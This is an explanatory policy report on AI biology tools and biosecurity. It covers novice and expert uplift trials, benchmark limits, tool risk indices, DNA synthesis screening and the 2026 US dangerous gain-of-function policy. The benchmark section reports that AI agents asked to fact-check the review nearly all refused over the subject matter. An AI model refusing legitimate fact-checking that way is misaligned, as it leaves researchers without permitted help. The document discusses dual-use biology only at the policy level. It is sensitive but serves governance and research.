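# Whether AI biology tools call for new rules in institutional review, research funding and preprint screening

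## AI biology tools, dual-use research and the three points of control

AI biology tools are artificial intelligence systems that analyse, predict, design or help to make biological sequences, molecules or experiments. Scientists use them mostly for medicine, farming and basic research, but some of this work could also help someone who wants to cause an outbreak. In response, some researchers now want rule changes at the universities that review research, the agencies that fund it, and preprint servers, which are public websites such as bioRxiv that post papers before peer review. Each of these bodies can stop or alter a project before its results spread.

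### What the tools do

The best-known AI biology tools predict the structure of proteins. A protein is a chain of amino acids that folds into a shape, which largely determines what the protein does. Biologists had tried for fifty years to predict that shape from the chain alone before AlphaFold and RoseTTAFold made it possible in 2021, according to the US National Academies' *The Age of AI in the Life Sciences* (2025). A laboratory studying how plants survive frost can now get a likely shape for its protein in an afternoon.

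Design models work in the other direction. The user describes a shape or function, and the model proposes a sequence to fit it. RFdiffusion, an example given in *Towards Responsible Governance of Biological Design Tools* (Moulange, Langenkamp and colleagues, 2023), could draft a protein that binds to a cancer marker in a blood test. Genome models do something similar with DNA. A crop scientist might use one to design a genetic switch that turns on a wheat gene only in dry soil.

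General language models such as ChatGPT are relevant too, although the National Academies study covered only models trained on biological data. A student can have one compare twenty papers on soil bacteria. It can also act as the front end for a specialised tool. Halstead's *Managing Risks from AI-Enabled Biological Tools* describes a general model that takes a request in plain language, picks and programs the right biological tool, and translates the result back. This matters for policy because the difficulty of specialised software used to keep most people from using it.

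Automated laboratories, also called self-driving or cloud laboratories, run experiments with little or no human participation. One might test several hundred recipes for growing baker's yeast overnight. These laboratories close only part of the gap between a design on a screen and a physical result. The Congressional Research Service points out in *Artificial Intelligence and Biosecurity Issues* (2026) that someone still has to synthesise and test an AI-generated design to learn whether it has any value, or poses any risk, beyond the model's prediction.

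Specialised tools are cheap to build by the standards of AI. Moulange and colleagues put the cost of training RoseTTAFold at about $10,000 in 2023, against a reported $63 million for GPT-4, then the most capable language model. Academic groups and start-ups in many countries can therefore build them, and Halstead found that developers release the vast majority of the leading ones openly. Anyone can download the weights (the learned numbers that make up the model) of an open tool, run or change it, and remove its built-in safeguards. This is a major reason attention has turned to the institutions around the tools.

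### Dual use, accidents and misuse

Nearly all biology is dual-use in a weak sense, since knowledge of how a disease works can serve a doctor or an attacker, so policymakers need a narrower category. Dual-use research of concern (DURC) is legitimate life science research whose results someone could misapply, with little or no change, to do serious harm. A related category in the 2024 US policy, pathogens with enhanced pandemic potential (PEPPs), covers pathogens that researchers have made more likely to cause a pandemic. People often call this kind of work "gain-of-function" research, which causes confusion because biologists use the same phrase for routine genetic methods that raise no concern.

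Even specialists find it hard to decide which research to control. The National Academies note that experiments that could make a pathogen harder to fight can also help develop countermeasures against it. They add that basic research usually advances in small increments, which makes it very difficult to decide in advance which information deserves protection.

Oversight is divided into biosafety and biosecurity. Biosafety is protection against accidents, such as a laboratory worker catching an infection or an organism escaping. It relies on physical measures, including sealed cabinets, protective clothing and four graded levels of laboratory containment. Biosecurity is protection against theft and deliberate misuse. In the United States, the Federal Select Agent Program does much of this by registering whoever holds certain dangerous agents and toxins. In 2022 that meant 8,516 people and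 234 organisations, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Oversight of Laboratory Biosafety and Biosecurity* (2024). Research done entirely by computer, known as in silico research, has no biosafety risk because it involves no biological material, but it can still have a biosecurity risk.

That risk usually takes the form of an information hazard, the philosopher Nick Bostrom's term for a risk that arises from spreading true information. Researchers who study AI and biology face this problem in their own work. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026) acknowledges that its findings might draw attention to how far language models help people with little training. It justifies publication on the ground that hiding the evidence would leave those who design safeguards uninformed. Reasonable people could have decided not to publish. Such decisions are uncomfortable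 because nobody can recall a file once copies exist.

### One project from idea to journal

A group at an American university might want an enzyme that breaks down plastic waste. It would design the enzyme with a protein model, then produce and test it in a standard laboratory bacterium.

Only the principal investigator, who leads the group, can stop a project at the idea stage. She can download an open model and try a few designs without any outside body knowing or having to be told.

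The grant application is the first point at which outsiders review the project. A funding agency can reject the proposal, ask for changes, or attach conditions that last as long as the funding. Under the US policy of July 2026, the investigator also signs an attestation stating whether the project falls in a restricted category. The main category is dangerous gain-of-function (DGOF) research, which makes a biological agent more dangerous in one of seven listed ways and could seriously harm society. A local panel called an institutional review entity (IRE) would have to assess the project if the investigator thought it might fall in a restricted category, but work on a plastic-eating enzyme clearly does not.

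Before the bench work starts, the project goes to the institutional biosafety committee (IBC), the local committee that reviews laboratory work with recombinant or synthetic genetic material. Guidelines from the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main US funder of medical research, require this review, and they can bind a whole university even where NIH did not fund the experiment. The committee can demand stricter containment or withhold approval, but its review of a harmless enzyme in a harmless bacterium will be light. It considers risk groups, containment, protective equipment and staff health. It does not consider whether the eventual paper might teach readers something dangerous, unless the university has widened the committee's job. The Congressional Research Service reports that many universities have done so for other hazards.

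To begin the experiment, the group has to turn its digital sequence into physical DNA, which it will probably order from a company. The order is then subject to DNA synthesis screening, a control that belongs to none of the three bodies. The supplier compares the ordered sequence with a list of sequences linked to dangerous pathogens and toxins, and checks that the customer is who they claim to be and has a legitimate purpose. It can hold or refuse a suspicious order. According to *The Evolution of the United States Nucleic Acid Screening Policies* (Epstein, Williams and Sharkey, 2026), the practice began with private companies, which took the first steps against misuse after scientists chemically synthesised poliovirus in 2002, and screening software was available for voluntary use by the mid-2000s.

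A White House policy of 5 November 2026 first made screening a firm condition of US federal life science funding. It takes full effect in October 2027. NTI, a non-profit security organisation, sets out the main terms in *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?* Grant holders must buy from certified suppliers, who must screen every order of 50 or more nucleotides (the letters of DNA), verify their customers and report flagged orders. The policy also covers benchtop synthesisers, which print DNA in the laboratory. It does not cover privately funded laboratories, companies or individuals.

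Once the group has results, it posts a preprint. The server's staff and volunteers can decline it, but they work quickly. *The Biosecurity Blind Spot* (Sharma, Singh and colleagues, 2026) describes bioRxiv's screening as favouring speed over the deeper risk assessment typical of journals. Journal editors and reviewers, who come last, have the time and authority to ask for cuts or reject the paper, but by then the full text may have been public for months.

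A second group does no bench work. It designs a thousand enzymes, compares them on a computer and publishes the sequences together with the model that produced them. No recombinant material exists, so the biosafety committee has nothing to review, and no one orders DNA. If the work runs on existing equipment, it may need no grant of its own and so no attestation. The first outsider to see the work may be whoever handles the preprint submission, and a group that puts the model on its own website avoids even that check. The lack of review does no harm when the enzyme digests plastic, but the same route is open to sequences designed for any purpose, including harmful ones.

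### How US oversight came to rely on lists

The reason is partly historical. In 2004 a National Research Council committee described the dual-use problem in the Fink report and recommended review of certain "experiments of concern". Gillum, Knight and Vogel (2025) describe in *Understanding biosafety practitioner perspectives* how a federal advisory board then helped to establish the label DURC, and how the government followed with a general policy in 2012, a companion policy for research institutions in 2014, and guidance in 2017 on pathogens that experiments might make more capable of causing a pandemic. The 2014 policy covered 15 agents and toxins. In May 2024 the White House merged all of these into one much broader policy. It covered the whole select agent list, which had 68 entries that August, along with other high-risk pathogens, and it listed nine experimental outcomes, among them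 greater transmissibility and resistance to treatment. A project counted as DURC if it involved a listed agent and could reasonably lead to a listed outcome, and if the institution or funder judged that it met the general definition. The policy never took effect. President Trump rescinded it by executive order in May 2025, and the July 2026 policy replaced it.

Lists are quick to use, since a biosafety officer can check a name in a minute, but they go out of date. The Congressional Research Service quotes the objection that a list "assumes that we already know what to worry about". This objection is stronger for design models, because their purpose is to propose sequences that no one has catalogued. The 2024 policy would have done little to help, because it left computational work outside its requirements and only encouraged institutions to oversee models that could directly enable the design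 of a PEPP or a new agent or toxin. None of these policies covered research without federal money, although by one 2023 estimate roughly a quarter of US research on human pathogens may take place in the private sector.

### Whether the three checks still suffice

Do AI tools make institutional review, funding rules and preprint screening inadequate, and if so, which change is justified? The gap in the computational route existed before AI. A new rule is justified only if the tools also give enough uplift to matter, where uplift is the extra ability a person gains from using a tool. There must also be some reason to think that a reviewer at one of these three points would catch the dangerous case without obstructing other research. There are four main answers, and some people hold more than one.

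Sharma and colleagues want change now, at all three points. After using a language model to look for dual-use content in bioRxiv papers, they call for metadata-level monitoring, in which software checks titles and abstracts rather than full papers. They also want controlled access for high-risk methods, with summaries open to everyone and details available only to people whose identity and purpose have been checked. More than 100 researchers have endorsed a framework that would start with the data instead, treating certain infectious disease datasets much as hospitals treat sensitive health records (Axios, *AI's big biosecurity blind spot*, 2026). Supporters of both proposals see them as urgent because publication is irreversible. Monitoring is limited by the base rate, the share of all papers that actually have the property being looked for. If that share is tiny, even a good screen will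 mostly flag innocent work.

A more patient approach is to prepare rules in advance and apply them only once tools cross set thresholds. *The "If-Then" Approach to AI Biosecurity* (2025), a commentary from the University of Virginia, presents this as the National Academies' alternative to blanket restrictions based on hypothetical risks. To monitor tools, Halstead proposes that governments list the capabilities that would worry them, then regularly search the published literature for signs that released tools have them. This avoids dangerous experiments and leaves harmless tools unrestricted. But if the evidence appears in the same week as the model weights, any rule it triggers will come too late for that model.

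A third group would focus mainly on DNA synthesis instead, because a harmful design does nothing until someone makes it, and orders can be screened whether the sequence came from an AI model or a textbook. Monrad, Janika and Tessa (2026), in *Our work to secure the bioscience supply chain*, call synthetic DNA an outstanding chokepoint and want more than 80% of providers to screen both orders and customers by 2030. The idea has unusually wide support. The chief executives of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Microsoft AI, along with Nobel laureates and leaders of DNA manufacturers, signed a June 2026 letter asking Congress to make screening mandatory, according to FAI's *In Support of Mandatory Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening and Recordkeeping* (2026). But the US standards institute, NIST, has warned that current screening tools could miss new AI-designed sequences. Gigi Gronvall of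 Johns Hopkins, responding to the November policy, considers screening necessary but only one means among many, and also wants more spent on vaccines and hospital readiness, according to 王 (2026) in *美国出台监管合成DNA的新规定*.

The last answer is to add no new limits on openness. Free access to code, data and methods lets scientists check and build on one another's work, and it speeds up the development of vaccines and drugs. Defenders of existing oversight made much the same argument before AI became the issue. According to the Congressional Research Service's summary, they hold that current rules give adequate protection at a reasonable cost, and that stricter ones could slow innovation or push research to countries with less oversight. That last worry is more plausible for open tools that many groups can build for $10,000 than for a high-containment laboratory, which is hard to move. The argument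 is weakest where a single paper or model would give real help to someone who could not otherwise have done harm, and how often that happens is an empirical question.

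## Judging how much AI tools add to biological risk

Someone who says that AI raises biological risk may mean that it helps novices follow known methods, that it helps experts design something new, or that it increases the volume of biological work and so the number of accidents. Each claim needs different evidence and calls for a different rule. Novices working outside institutions don't apply for grants or go before biosafety committees, so proof that AI helps them would mainly support safeguards on the models and DNA synthesis screening. Most experts work at institutions and publish papers, so universities, funders and preprint servers can reach them. Biosafety committees already exist to prevent accidents.

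### Novices and known methods

Until recently, there was very little evidence from real laboratories on how much AI helps novices. *The Reality of AI and Biorisk* (2024) reviewed the early literature, found it often speculative, and saw no immediate risk from either language models or specialised biology tools. Brent and McKelvey (2025), in *Contemporary Foundation AI Models Increase Biological Weapons Risk*, concluded instead that models could already guide a motivated user towards a biological weapon. Two studies from February 2026 have improved the evidence, though they seem at first to contradict each other.

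*LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* tested people on biology tasks done at a computer. Ten participants from fields such as English and philosophy answered hard biology questions over two months, alternating between using AI and using only the internet. Another 47, who had science backgrounds and could program, typically did one long coding task each, either with AI or without it. Participants were 4.16 times as accurate with AI as without it (95% confidence interval 2.63 to 6.87). Novices with AI beat experts on three of the four question sets that experts had also taken. This comparison somewhat favors the novices, because the experts had only 15 to 30 minutes per question and could not use AI. Surprisingly, the models often scored higher alone than with a novice using them.

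Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, tested whether AI models help novices do laboratory work. They recruited 153 people around Boston, mostly undergraduates, none with more than two weeks of relevant hands-on experience. Over eight weeks in the summer of 2025, each could attend 39 four-hour sessions in a fully equipped laboratory. The researchers randomly assigned 77 participants to use the internet and the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, and the other 76 to use the internet alone. The models ran without the filters that normally block dangerous requests. Everyone worked without instruction on five tasks, ranging from measuring liquids accurately to producing a harmless virus of a kind used in gene therapy. Together, these tasks stood in for the work of making a virus from its genetic sequence.

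The main outcome was the number of people who completed the three core tasks. Four of the 77 people with AI did so (5.2%), compared with five of the 76 without it (6.6%). Chance could easily explain this difference.

The detailed results look better for AI. In the task of keeping human cells alive and growing, 68.8% of the AI group succeeded, compared with 55.3% of the others, and they did so about six days sooner. The AI group was also ahead at 21 of the 22 intermediate steps tracked. In an unplanned analysis that pooled all the tasks, Hong and colleagues estimated that AI made success at a typical task about 1.4 times as likely. The plausible range ran from 0.74, which would mean AI made success less likely, to 2.62.

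This trial cannot show that AI gives novices no help. Hong and colleagues planned it assuming that about 19% of the internet group and 40% of the AI group would finish, but so few people finished that it had only about a one-in-three chance of detecting a doubling of the odds. The trial does make a very large effect from mid-2025 models unlikely. An earlier pilot at Los Alamos National Laboratory, reported in *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (2025), had at most ten participants, too few to support a conclusion. It started from the same observation, that an untrained person usually lacks skill rather than knowledge.

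The two February studies are compatible, given how participants used the models. Hong and colleagues found that participants got usable instructions for growing cells, but that the models often gave wrong answers on the DNA assembly task, and a novice has little way of noticing the errors. Both the AI group and the other group named YouTube as their most helpful resource, presumably because it is easier to learn a hand movement by watching it. Four in ten people in the AI group never uploaded a photograph to a model. The AI group's belief that AI was helping them fell between the second week and the eighth, while the other group became more convinced that it would have helped.

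The models in the trial are now well over a year old, and Hong and colleagues warn against treating their result as an estimate of the worst case. METR (2026), which evaluates AI models and had a researcher help run the trial, notes that developers released four new frontier models during the trial. It proposes repeating such trials about twice a year. The first cost $1.9 million, about as much as a good set of test questions, and METR considers skilled staff harder to find than funding.

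### Benchmark scores and real-world risk

Most claims about dangerous AI capabilities are based on benchmarks, which are fixed sets of questions with known answers. For example, OpenAI's o3 model outscored 94% of expert virologists on troubleshooting questions in their own specialities. *AI Biosecurity Benchmarks and Real-World Risk* (Turner, 2026) reviews what such tests measure and how far they are from estimating real-world risk.

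The distance is large because a benchmark begins with a well-formed question and ends with an answer. Someone working in a laboratory has to notice that something has gone wrong, describe it in the right terms, judge whether the reply makes sense, and carry it out by hand. Risk also depends on much that happens outside the laboratory. The National Academies' framework for assessing biological threats has four parts: how usable the technology is, how usable the product would be as a weapon, what resources and expertise the people involved would need, and how well society could limit the damage. A question-and-answer test gives some evidence about the usability of the technology and a little about the resources and expertise needed.

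Modest help with every step of a project can raise the chance of success more than a large improvement in one step. Suppose, for illustration, that a project has five independent steps and a person has a 50% chance of completing each. The whole project then succeeds about 3% of the time. An AI model that makes one step certain raises that to only about 6%, while a model that raises every step from 50% to 70% brings it to about 17%. This is a reason to take the small but widespread gains in the Boston trial seriously, even though its main result showed no effect.

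A score may also understate what people can do once they have learned to use a model well or connected it to other software. Developers often test models with their safeguards switched off, so a score may overstate what an ordinary user can get from them. Turner ran into those safeguards when he asked a team of AI agents to check the facts in his review. Nearly every model he tried refused at some point because of the subject matter, and he finished the checking by hand.

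METR explains that developers could once treat a below-expert score on a biology benchmark as a reason to rule out serious risk, but that most of these benchmarks can't be used this way now that models do better on them. A university or funder that learns a model has beaten virologists on a test therefore has grounds to ask for better evidence, but the score alone is a poor basis for a new rule.

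### Experts and new designs

Specialised design tools raise a different concern from chatbots. Halstead argues that some of these tools could advance the science and make deadlier attacks possible, rather than lower the skill needed for existing kinds of attack. The people best placed to misuse such a tool would already have scientific training.

The National Academies report of March 2025 is the most thorough assessment of these tools. Its committee considered three harmful uses in order of difficulty. It found that existing tools could design or redesign simple molecules such as toxins, although the damage would probably be local rather than epidemic. The tools might also help make existing pathogens more harmful by predicting some specific features, but poor data and biological complexity limited them. The committee found that no available tool could design a virus from scratch and that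 no known dataset could train one to do so.

The committee's reasoning was mostly about data. AlphaFold learned from about 200,000 protein structures that laboratories had worked out over decades, and scientists can measure a protein's structure directly. How easily a virus spreads and how ill it makes people depend on many genes, the host and evolution, and few datasets link those traits to a sequence. (Some proposals to limit access to pathogen data are based on this shortage.) Even with the unusually good data on the harmless viruses used in gene therapy, designers had to generate many candidates and narrow them down through rounds of testing. The committee added that better design software does not ease the bottleneck in physical production.

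Part of this assessment went out of date within months. *Generative AI for Biosciences* (Zhang, Chakraborty and colleagues, 2025) describes how King and colleagues used genome language models to design whole genomes for bacteriophages, viruses that infect bacteria. Sixteen of the designs worked in the laboratory, and some outperformed their natural templates. In August 2026 a Stanford team reported using generative AI to design a synthetic virus, according to *How AI makes biological research more dangerous* (Bettelheim and Owens, 2026).

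The committee's statement that no tool could design a virus is therefore wrong today. Its narrower formal conclusion was that the tools could not be used to design and build agents that spread and have epidemic or pandemic potential, and a virus that infects only bacteria does not refute that. The argument about missing data on human disease also still has force. But the committee had listed the design of fully replicating infectious agents among four developments to watch for, and by the end of the same year researchers had designed a virus that infects bacteria. Anyone who cites the 2025 report as reassurance should say which of its findings they mean. In August 2026, Steph Guerra, the lead author of a more recent RAND report, still judged that "most dangerous thresholds have not yet been crossed" (Axios, *A roadmap for safeguarding against AI bioweapons*, 2026).

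General language models, which the committee left out, are now capable enough to be useful to experts as well. Anthropic sorts its models by two thresholds. Models that reach the lower one, CB-1, could help with known chemical or biological weapons, and models that reach the higher one, CB-2, could help with novel ones. In its *Claude Fable 5* system card of June 2026, Anthropic placed Mythos 5, the restricted version of the model, above CB-1 and below CB-2. It called this "a much less clear judgment than for previous models" and said that Mythos 5 without safeguards could significantly help well-resourced attackers. Anthropic gave Claude Opus 5 the same classification.

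Anthropic has since gone somewhat further in describing the general-access version, Fable 5. According to its *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards*, the model outperforms experts on some highly complex biological tasks and could give a malicious actor capabilities they could not find elsewhere. Anthropic again concluded that the later Mythos 5.1 did not reach the higher threshold. MCNAIR's *Review of the CB risk determination*, an outside assessment of the public evidence, points out that this conclusion depends heavily on tests that people have to run and grade.

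A few of those tests are proper comparisons. For an earlier model, Claude Mythos Preview, Anthropic ran trials in which biologists wrote a virology protocol or planned for a catastrophic scenario. Among 33 PhD-level participants, those with AI earned about 64% of the available marks, and those with only the internet earned 37%. None of the plans was fully workable. These results are better evidence of how much AI helps experts than any benchmark, but they concern written plans, and Anthropic was testing its own model.

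*LLMs didn't help novices build viruses*, an essay on the Boston trial, argues that researchers have been testing the wrong people, because experts will reach dangerous capabilities first. That seems right, and it makes the shortage of laboratory trials with experts the most serious gap in the evidence. According to METR, these trials are hard to run because experts are difficult to recruit, success is difficult to define when the task is new, and the research could produce something dangerous and so needs close oversight.

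There is some direct evidence that trained people seek AI help with worrying work. Bettelheim and Owens report that in September 2026 Anthropic disclosed five cases from the previous nine months in which users might have been helping to develop biological weapons. In two, researchers wanted help with gain-of-function work on dangerous viruses. Anthropic could not be sure of anyone's intent and did not treat the cases as a sign of an imminent attack, but it concluded that actors linked to states of concern were doing significant dual-use research. University review in the United States would not apply to most such groups.

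### How many tools are worrying

Two surveys have tried to count the specialised tools that deserve attention. The larger is the Global Risk Index for AI-enabled Biological Tools, which RAND produced with the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British think tank. The team found 1,131 tools through the scientific literature, expert suggestions and targeted searches, identified 367 that might have frontier capabilities, and chose 57 of those for a full rating (Zakaria, 2026).

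| Rating in the Global Risk Index | Tools | Share of the 57 |
|---|---|---|
| Red: action recommended | 13 | 23% |
| Amber: consider action case by case | 15 | 26% |
| No immediate action required | 29 | 51% |

Eight of the 13 Red tools are fully open source. Anyone may already have copied them, so a new access rule would affect only their successors.

The 23% is probably too high as an estimate of the share of all biology tools that are dangerous, because the team picked the 57 from among the most advanced and made sure that they covered different types of task and different misuse-relevant capabilities. The 13 Red tools are about 1% of the 1,131 found, but that figure is too low because most of the shortlist never received a full rating. A Red rating is a reason to test a tool more closely, as Zakaria recommends, rather than proof that someone could do harm with it.

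The other count comes from Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI models. Only 3% of the 375 biology models it surveyed, about 11, had any safeguards. This is less alarming than it sounds, because some biology models, such as one that sorts images of plant cells, probably need no safeguards. Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier AI Agents and Biological Tools* (2026), a brief from an industry body of AI developers, also considers many classification and quality control tools much less of a concern. The share of high-risk models with safeguards would be more useful, but Epoch AI's total does not provide it.

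The surveys are mainly evidence against writing rules with broad triggers. A requirement that applied to any project using an AI biology tool would cover much of modern biology to reach a few dozen programs. A list of named tools would be far more precise, but it would need constant updating because most of the 57 had appeared in the 18 months before the research, and their developers were spread over 24 countries. RAND is now building a continuously updated version, which its *Risk Index Observatory (RIO) for AI Biological Tools* describes as a public website of summaries, with more detailed assessments for trusted government users. An institution could consult such a resource much more easily than it could maintain its own list.

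### More work and more accidents

The third claim is about accidents, which require neither a malicious person nor a scientific breakthrough. GovAI's *A Biosafety Agenda for AI-Bio Governance*, by Bhuvana Sudarshan and Rebecca Hersman, argues that AI lets more people attempt more ambitious experiments, and do them faster. If the chance of an accident in each experiment stays the same, doubling the number of experiments doubles the expected number of accidents.

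Sudarshan and Hersman are especially concerned with what they call gray zone actors: hobbyists, poorly funded laboratories and new companies that mean no harm but work at the edge of the normal safety system or outside it. A three-person start-up might once have hired an experienced microbiologist to run its first experiments. If an AI model can write the protocol, the start-up may decide not to hire one, and then it may have nobody who knows which biosafety cabinet to use.

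The argument is plausible, but the size of the effect is unknown. AI could also make accidents rarer. The National Academies note that design tools filter out weak candidates, so projects need fewer physical experiments. In the Boston trial, people with AI needed fewer attempts to grow cells successfully. Robots also handle material that people would otherwise handle themselves. Nobody has collected accident rates in a usable form, so it is unclear whether these effects outweigh the growth in activity. GovAI therefore proposes a central registry of AI-related incidents and near misses.

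GovAI accepts that laboratory accidents are frequent but usually less serious than deliberate misuse. Its argument therefore supports moderate measures across many laboratories, such as asking funders to consider biosafety standards when they award grants and setting containment rules for self-driving laboratories, including when an experiment must stop for review. GovAI would also require proof of biosafety training for access to the most capable models. Universities and funders could adopt some of these steps with their existing staff and committees, and the steps would be useful even if AI turned out to add little risk.

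### Skill, materials and intent

Sceptics hold that AI changes only a small part of the obstacles to a biological attack. An attacker needs practical skill, suitable materials and equipment, and the intent to do serious harm. A model supplies only text and designs, and someone still has to make and test what it designs. The National Academies add that the basic problems of producing and delivering a biological weapon have not changed in recent years.

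The Boston trial offers the best support for this view. Hong and colleagues gave participants a working laboratory, a stock of reagents, eight weeks of paid time and models with no filters. They did not ask anyone to obtain materials, set up a laboratory or join the separate tasks into one project. Even so, about 19 in 20 failed to complete the core tasks.

The reply is that skill is the barrier that progress in AI is most likely to lower. Software can already run some experiments from start to finish. NTI's *AIxBio Horizon Scan Spring 2026* (2026) lists an OpenAI project in which GPT-5 drove an autonomous laboratory to make protein production cheaper. A robot that handles the liquids removes the need for much of the manual skill that the Boston novices lacked. Zakaria warns that connecting design tools to general AI, and to agents that repeat and improve experiments by themselves, could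 lower the barriers to misuse. Hong and colleagues state that their trial's findings do not cover such combinations.

Few people own a robotic laboratory, so an attacker who wanted to use one would usually have to rent time in someone else's and send the operator the experiment. Checks by operators therefore become more important as manual skill becomes less of a barrier. They will give less protection as the machines become cheaper and more people own them.

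AI lowers the other two barriers much less. It doesn't supply restricted materials, and there is little reason to think it makes many more people want to cause an epidemic. But very few people have had both the intent and the skill to cause one, and the *LLM Novice Uplift* study argues that AI enlarges the group with enough rare knowledge to try. Even if the number of people with bad intent never changes, more of them may become capable. Present evidence suggests the skill barrier was still high in mid-2025, but nobody can say with much confidence how high it is now.

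### What experts believe

With so little direct evidence, policymakers often turn to expert opinion. Zhang and colleagues conducted loosely structured interviews with 130 people: 43 from industry, 41 from universities, 29 from government and 17 from policy organisations. Of those interviewed, 76% stressed that AI misuse in biology was an urgent concern, 74% wanted clearer governance standards, and 47% doubted that current DNA synthesis screening is adequate. Published tests have found weaknesses in both this screening and the safeguards built into AI models.

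A random sample of working biologists might have answered differently. Zhang and colleagues describe their interviewees as biosecurity professionals, and some came from companies that sell screening technology. People who work on a danger tend to consider it urgent, and some of these interviewees would gain from stricter rules. Among the policy experts, 16 of 17 (94%) called misuse urgent, but that is a small group. The published percentages imply that roughly two-thirds of the industry and government interviewees, taken together, said the same.

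The guiding questions also directed interviewees towards problems. They covered which emerging risks people anticipated, how effective current practices were against AI-enabled threats, and what gaps people saw in existing systems. None covered the burdens new rules would impose, or whether interviewees would accept delays to their own research. A demand for "clearer governance standards" is also vague, and could mean simpler rules than those in force.

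Some of the numbers are inconsistent. Zhang and colleagues report that 91.8% of the people who considered misuse urgent also found current screening inadequate. That would be about 90 people, but 47% of the whole sample is only 61. The study is good evidence that concern is widespread among specialists in several sectors, but weak evidence for any exact percentage and no evidence for a particular rule at a university or preprint server.

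A September 2026 survey by the Institute for Security and Technology found a similar level of concern. Bettelheim and Owens report that 70% of more than 100 national security experts believed that AI meaningfully raises the risk of someone developing a biological weapon, or will within two to three years. These respondents, too, think about threats for a living.

Some such experts tried to predict the result of the Boston trial, so their judgment of AI's effects can be checked. Parry, Williams and colleagues surveyed 30 biosecurity experts, 17 virologists and 30 superforecasters (people with a record of accurate predictions) in *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*.

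| | Internet only | With AI |
|---|---|---|
| Median forecast, all respondents | 12% | 27% |
| Median forecast, virologists | 30% | 40% |
| Median forecast, superforecasters | 8% | 16% |
| Actual share completing the core tasks | 6.6% | 5.2% |

Every group expected AI to help much more than it did. The virologists, who knew the work best, overestimated its help the most, perhaps because they had forgotten how hard the work is for a beginner. The groups were small, so the size of the gaps between them is uncertain, although their ranking held up in a statistical check.

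Parry and colleagues also asked forecasters how likely it was that people would cause, by accident or on purpose, an outbreak in 2028 with at least 100,000 deaths or $1 trillion in damage. The median answer was 0.3%. It fell to 0.2% after respondents learned the trial's result, although 30 of the 65 who answered again did not change their estimate and nine raised it. When asked to imagine a later trial in which 25% of the AI group succeeded against 5% of the others, they put the risk at 0.7%. They therefore thought that even a fivefold uplift among novices would only about double the risk, but doubling a risk of 0.3% a year is serious. They expected 7% of an AI-assisted group to succeed in a 2026 repeat and 11% in 2030. Parry and colleagues note that AI models have so far tended to beat forecasters' near-term expectations on benchmarks. Finding out whether they will do so here would take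 another laboratory trial.

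## Checking what US policy already covers

How far existing US rules cover this risk depends mainly on the *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026), a 12-page document dated 20 July. It bars federal funding for the most dangerous experiments and creates a review for borderline ones. It treats work done entirely on a computer very differently from work that produces a living agent, so it is the right starting point for anyone considering a new rule for AI biology tools.

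The policy carries out Executive Order 14292, which President Trump signed on 5 May 2025, one day before the 2024 policy was due to take effect. The order also suspended federal funding for research that might be dangerous gain-of-function research. NIH responded within two days, and in June its *Implementation Update* (2025) set out how it would end or suspend such projects. Bryce Nickels, a Rutgers geneticist who had reviewed drafts of the replacement policy as an NIH contractor, told Reason (2025) in September that the White House had no practical reason to miss its deadline. The policy came out late, ten months after he spoke.

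### What counts as dangerous gain-of-function

A project is DGOF research if it meets an outcome test and a consequences test. To meet the outcome test, it must seek, achieve or carry a substantial risk of achieving at least one of seven results:

1. making a biological agent more harmful, which includes creating mirror organisms (hypothetical life forms built from mirror-image molecules);
2. disrupting a helpful immune response to the agent, or making a vaccine against it less effective;
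3. making the agent resistant to useful treatments, or harder to detect;
4. making it more stable, more transmissible or easier to spread;
5. changing which hosts or tissues it infects;
6. making people, animals or plants more susceptible to it;
7. creating or recreating an eradicated or extinct agent.

To meet the consequences test, the research must also be able to cause "significant negative societal consequences", meaning substantial harm to something like public health, farming, the economy, national security or the environment.

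The consequences test matters a great deal because the outcome test is so broad. Under the policy, a biological agent is roughly any microbe, infectious material or toxin that can harm a human, animal, plant "or other living organism". The AI-designed bacteriophages that King and colleagues made kill bacteria, so they appear to qualify, and changing which bacteria they infect would be one of the seven results. Ordinary phage research falls outside the policy only because nobody expects it to do serious damage to society.

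Research that could lead to one of the seven results, and to serious consequences, is "potential DGOF". Agencies may fund it, but only after a federal panel has reviewed it to make sure that it does not meet the full definition. The two categories differ mainly in how likely the result is. DGOF research is meant to produce a listed result or has a "substantial risk" of doing so. For potential DGOF, it seems to be enough that relevant experts would expect the result with "non-trivial likelihood", which excludes results that are technically possible but highly unlikely. The policy gives no number for either phrase, so two careful scientists could agree that an experiment has a 5% chance of making a virus more transmissible and still disagree about its category.

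The main change from the 2024 policy is the move from checking a list of agents to judging risk. This avoids the problems lists have with AI-designed organisms, but a biosafety officer now has to estimate what an experiment might do and how bad that would be.

A footnote in the new test allows reviewers to weigh a project's contribution to medical countermeasures, such as vaccines, against its possible harm. But once a project meets the DGOF definition, no panel can approve it for federal funding, whatever its benefits.

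### Who checks a proposal

Before applying for federal money, the principal investigator must judge whether the project is DGOF or potential DGOF and attest to her answer in writing. She must consider "informational" and "epistemic" risks as well as biological and physical ones. Her institution then attests that someone has evaluated the proposal and that her answer is correct. A designated official, the institutional contact for DGOF, certifies the application.

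An investigator who thinks her project may be restricted takes it to her institutional review entity (IRE). The IRE needs at least five members who know enough life science to review such work and have no conflict of interest. The policy encourages institutions to include local residents and members of the biosafety committee. The investigator and the IRE write a short risk-benefit analysis before she applies. If the agency is seriously considering the proposal, they write a full assessment and a risk mitigation plan. The plan must set out changes to the experiment that will keep it from becoming DGOF research.

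The agency checks every attestation on the proposals it is considering and looks for restricted work that investigators have missed. It sends potential DGOF projects to the independent third-party review body, a single panel for the whole government. The panel should normally give its recommendation within 90 days, or within 30 for emergencies and urgent national security work, and the agency then makes the funding decision. The panel is not fully independent, because the funding agencies set it up and government officials sit on it. Its members must have expertise in fields ranging from molecular biology to law enforcement and cybersecurity. Computational biology and AI are not required, though the panel can add other fields. An IRE also doesn't need a member who understands how a design model works.

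The review body may also audit a random sample of up to 25% of negative attestations each year. There is no minimum, and because every federal life science proposal needs an attestation, auditing a quarter of the negative ones would be a huge workload for one panel. Audits could catch investigators who wrongly answered no, but they wouldn't flag computational projects for which no was the correct answer.

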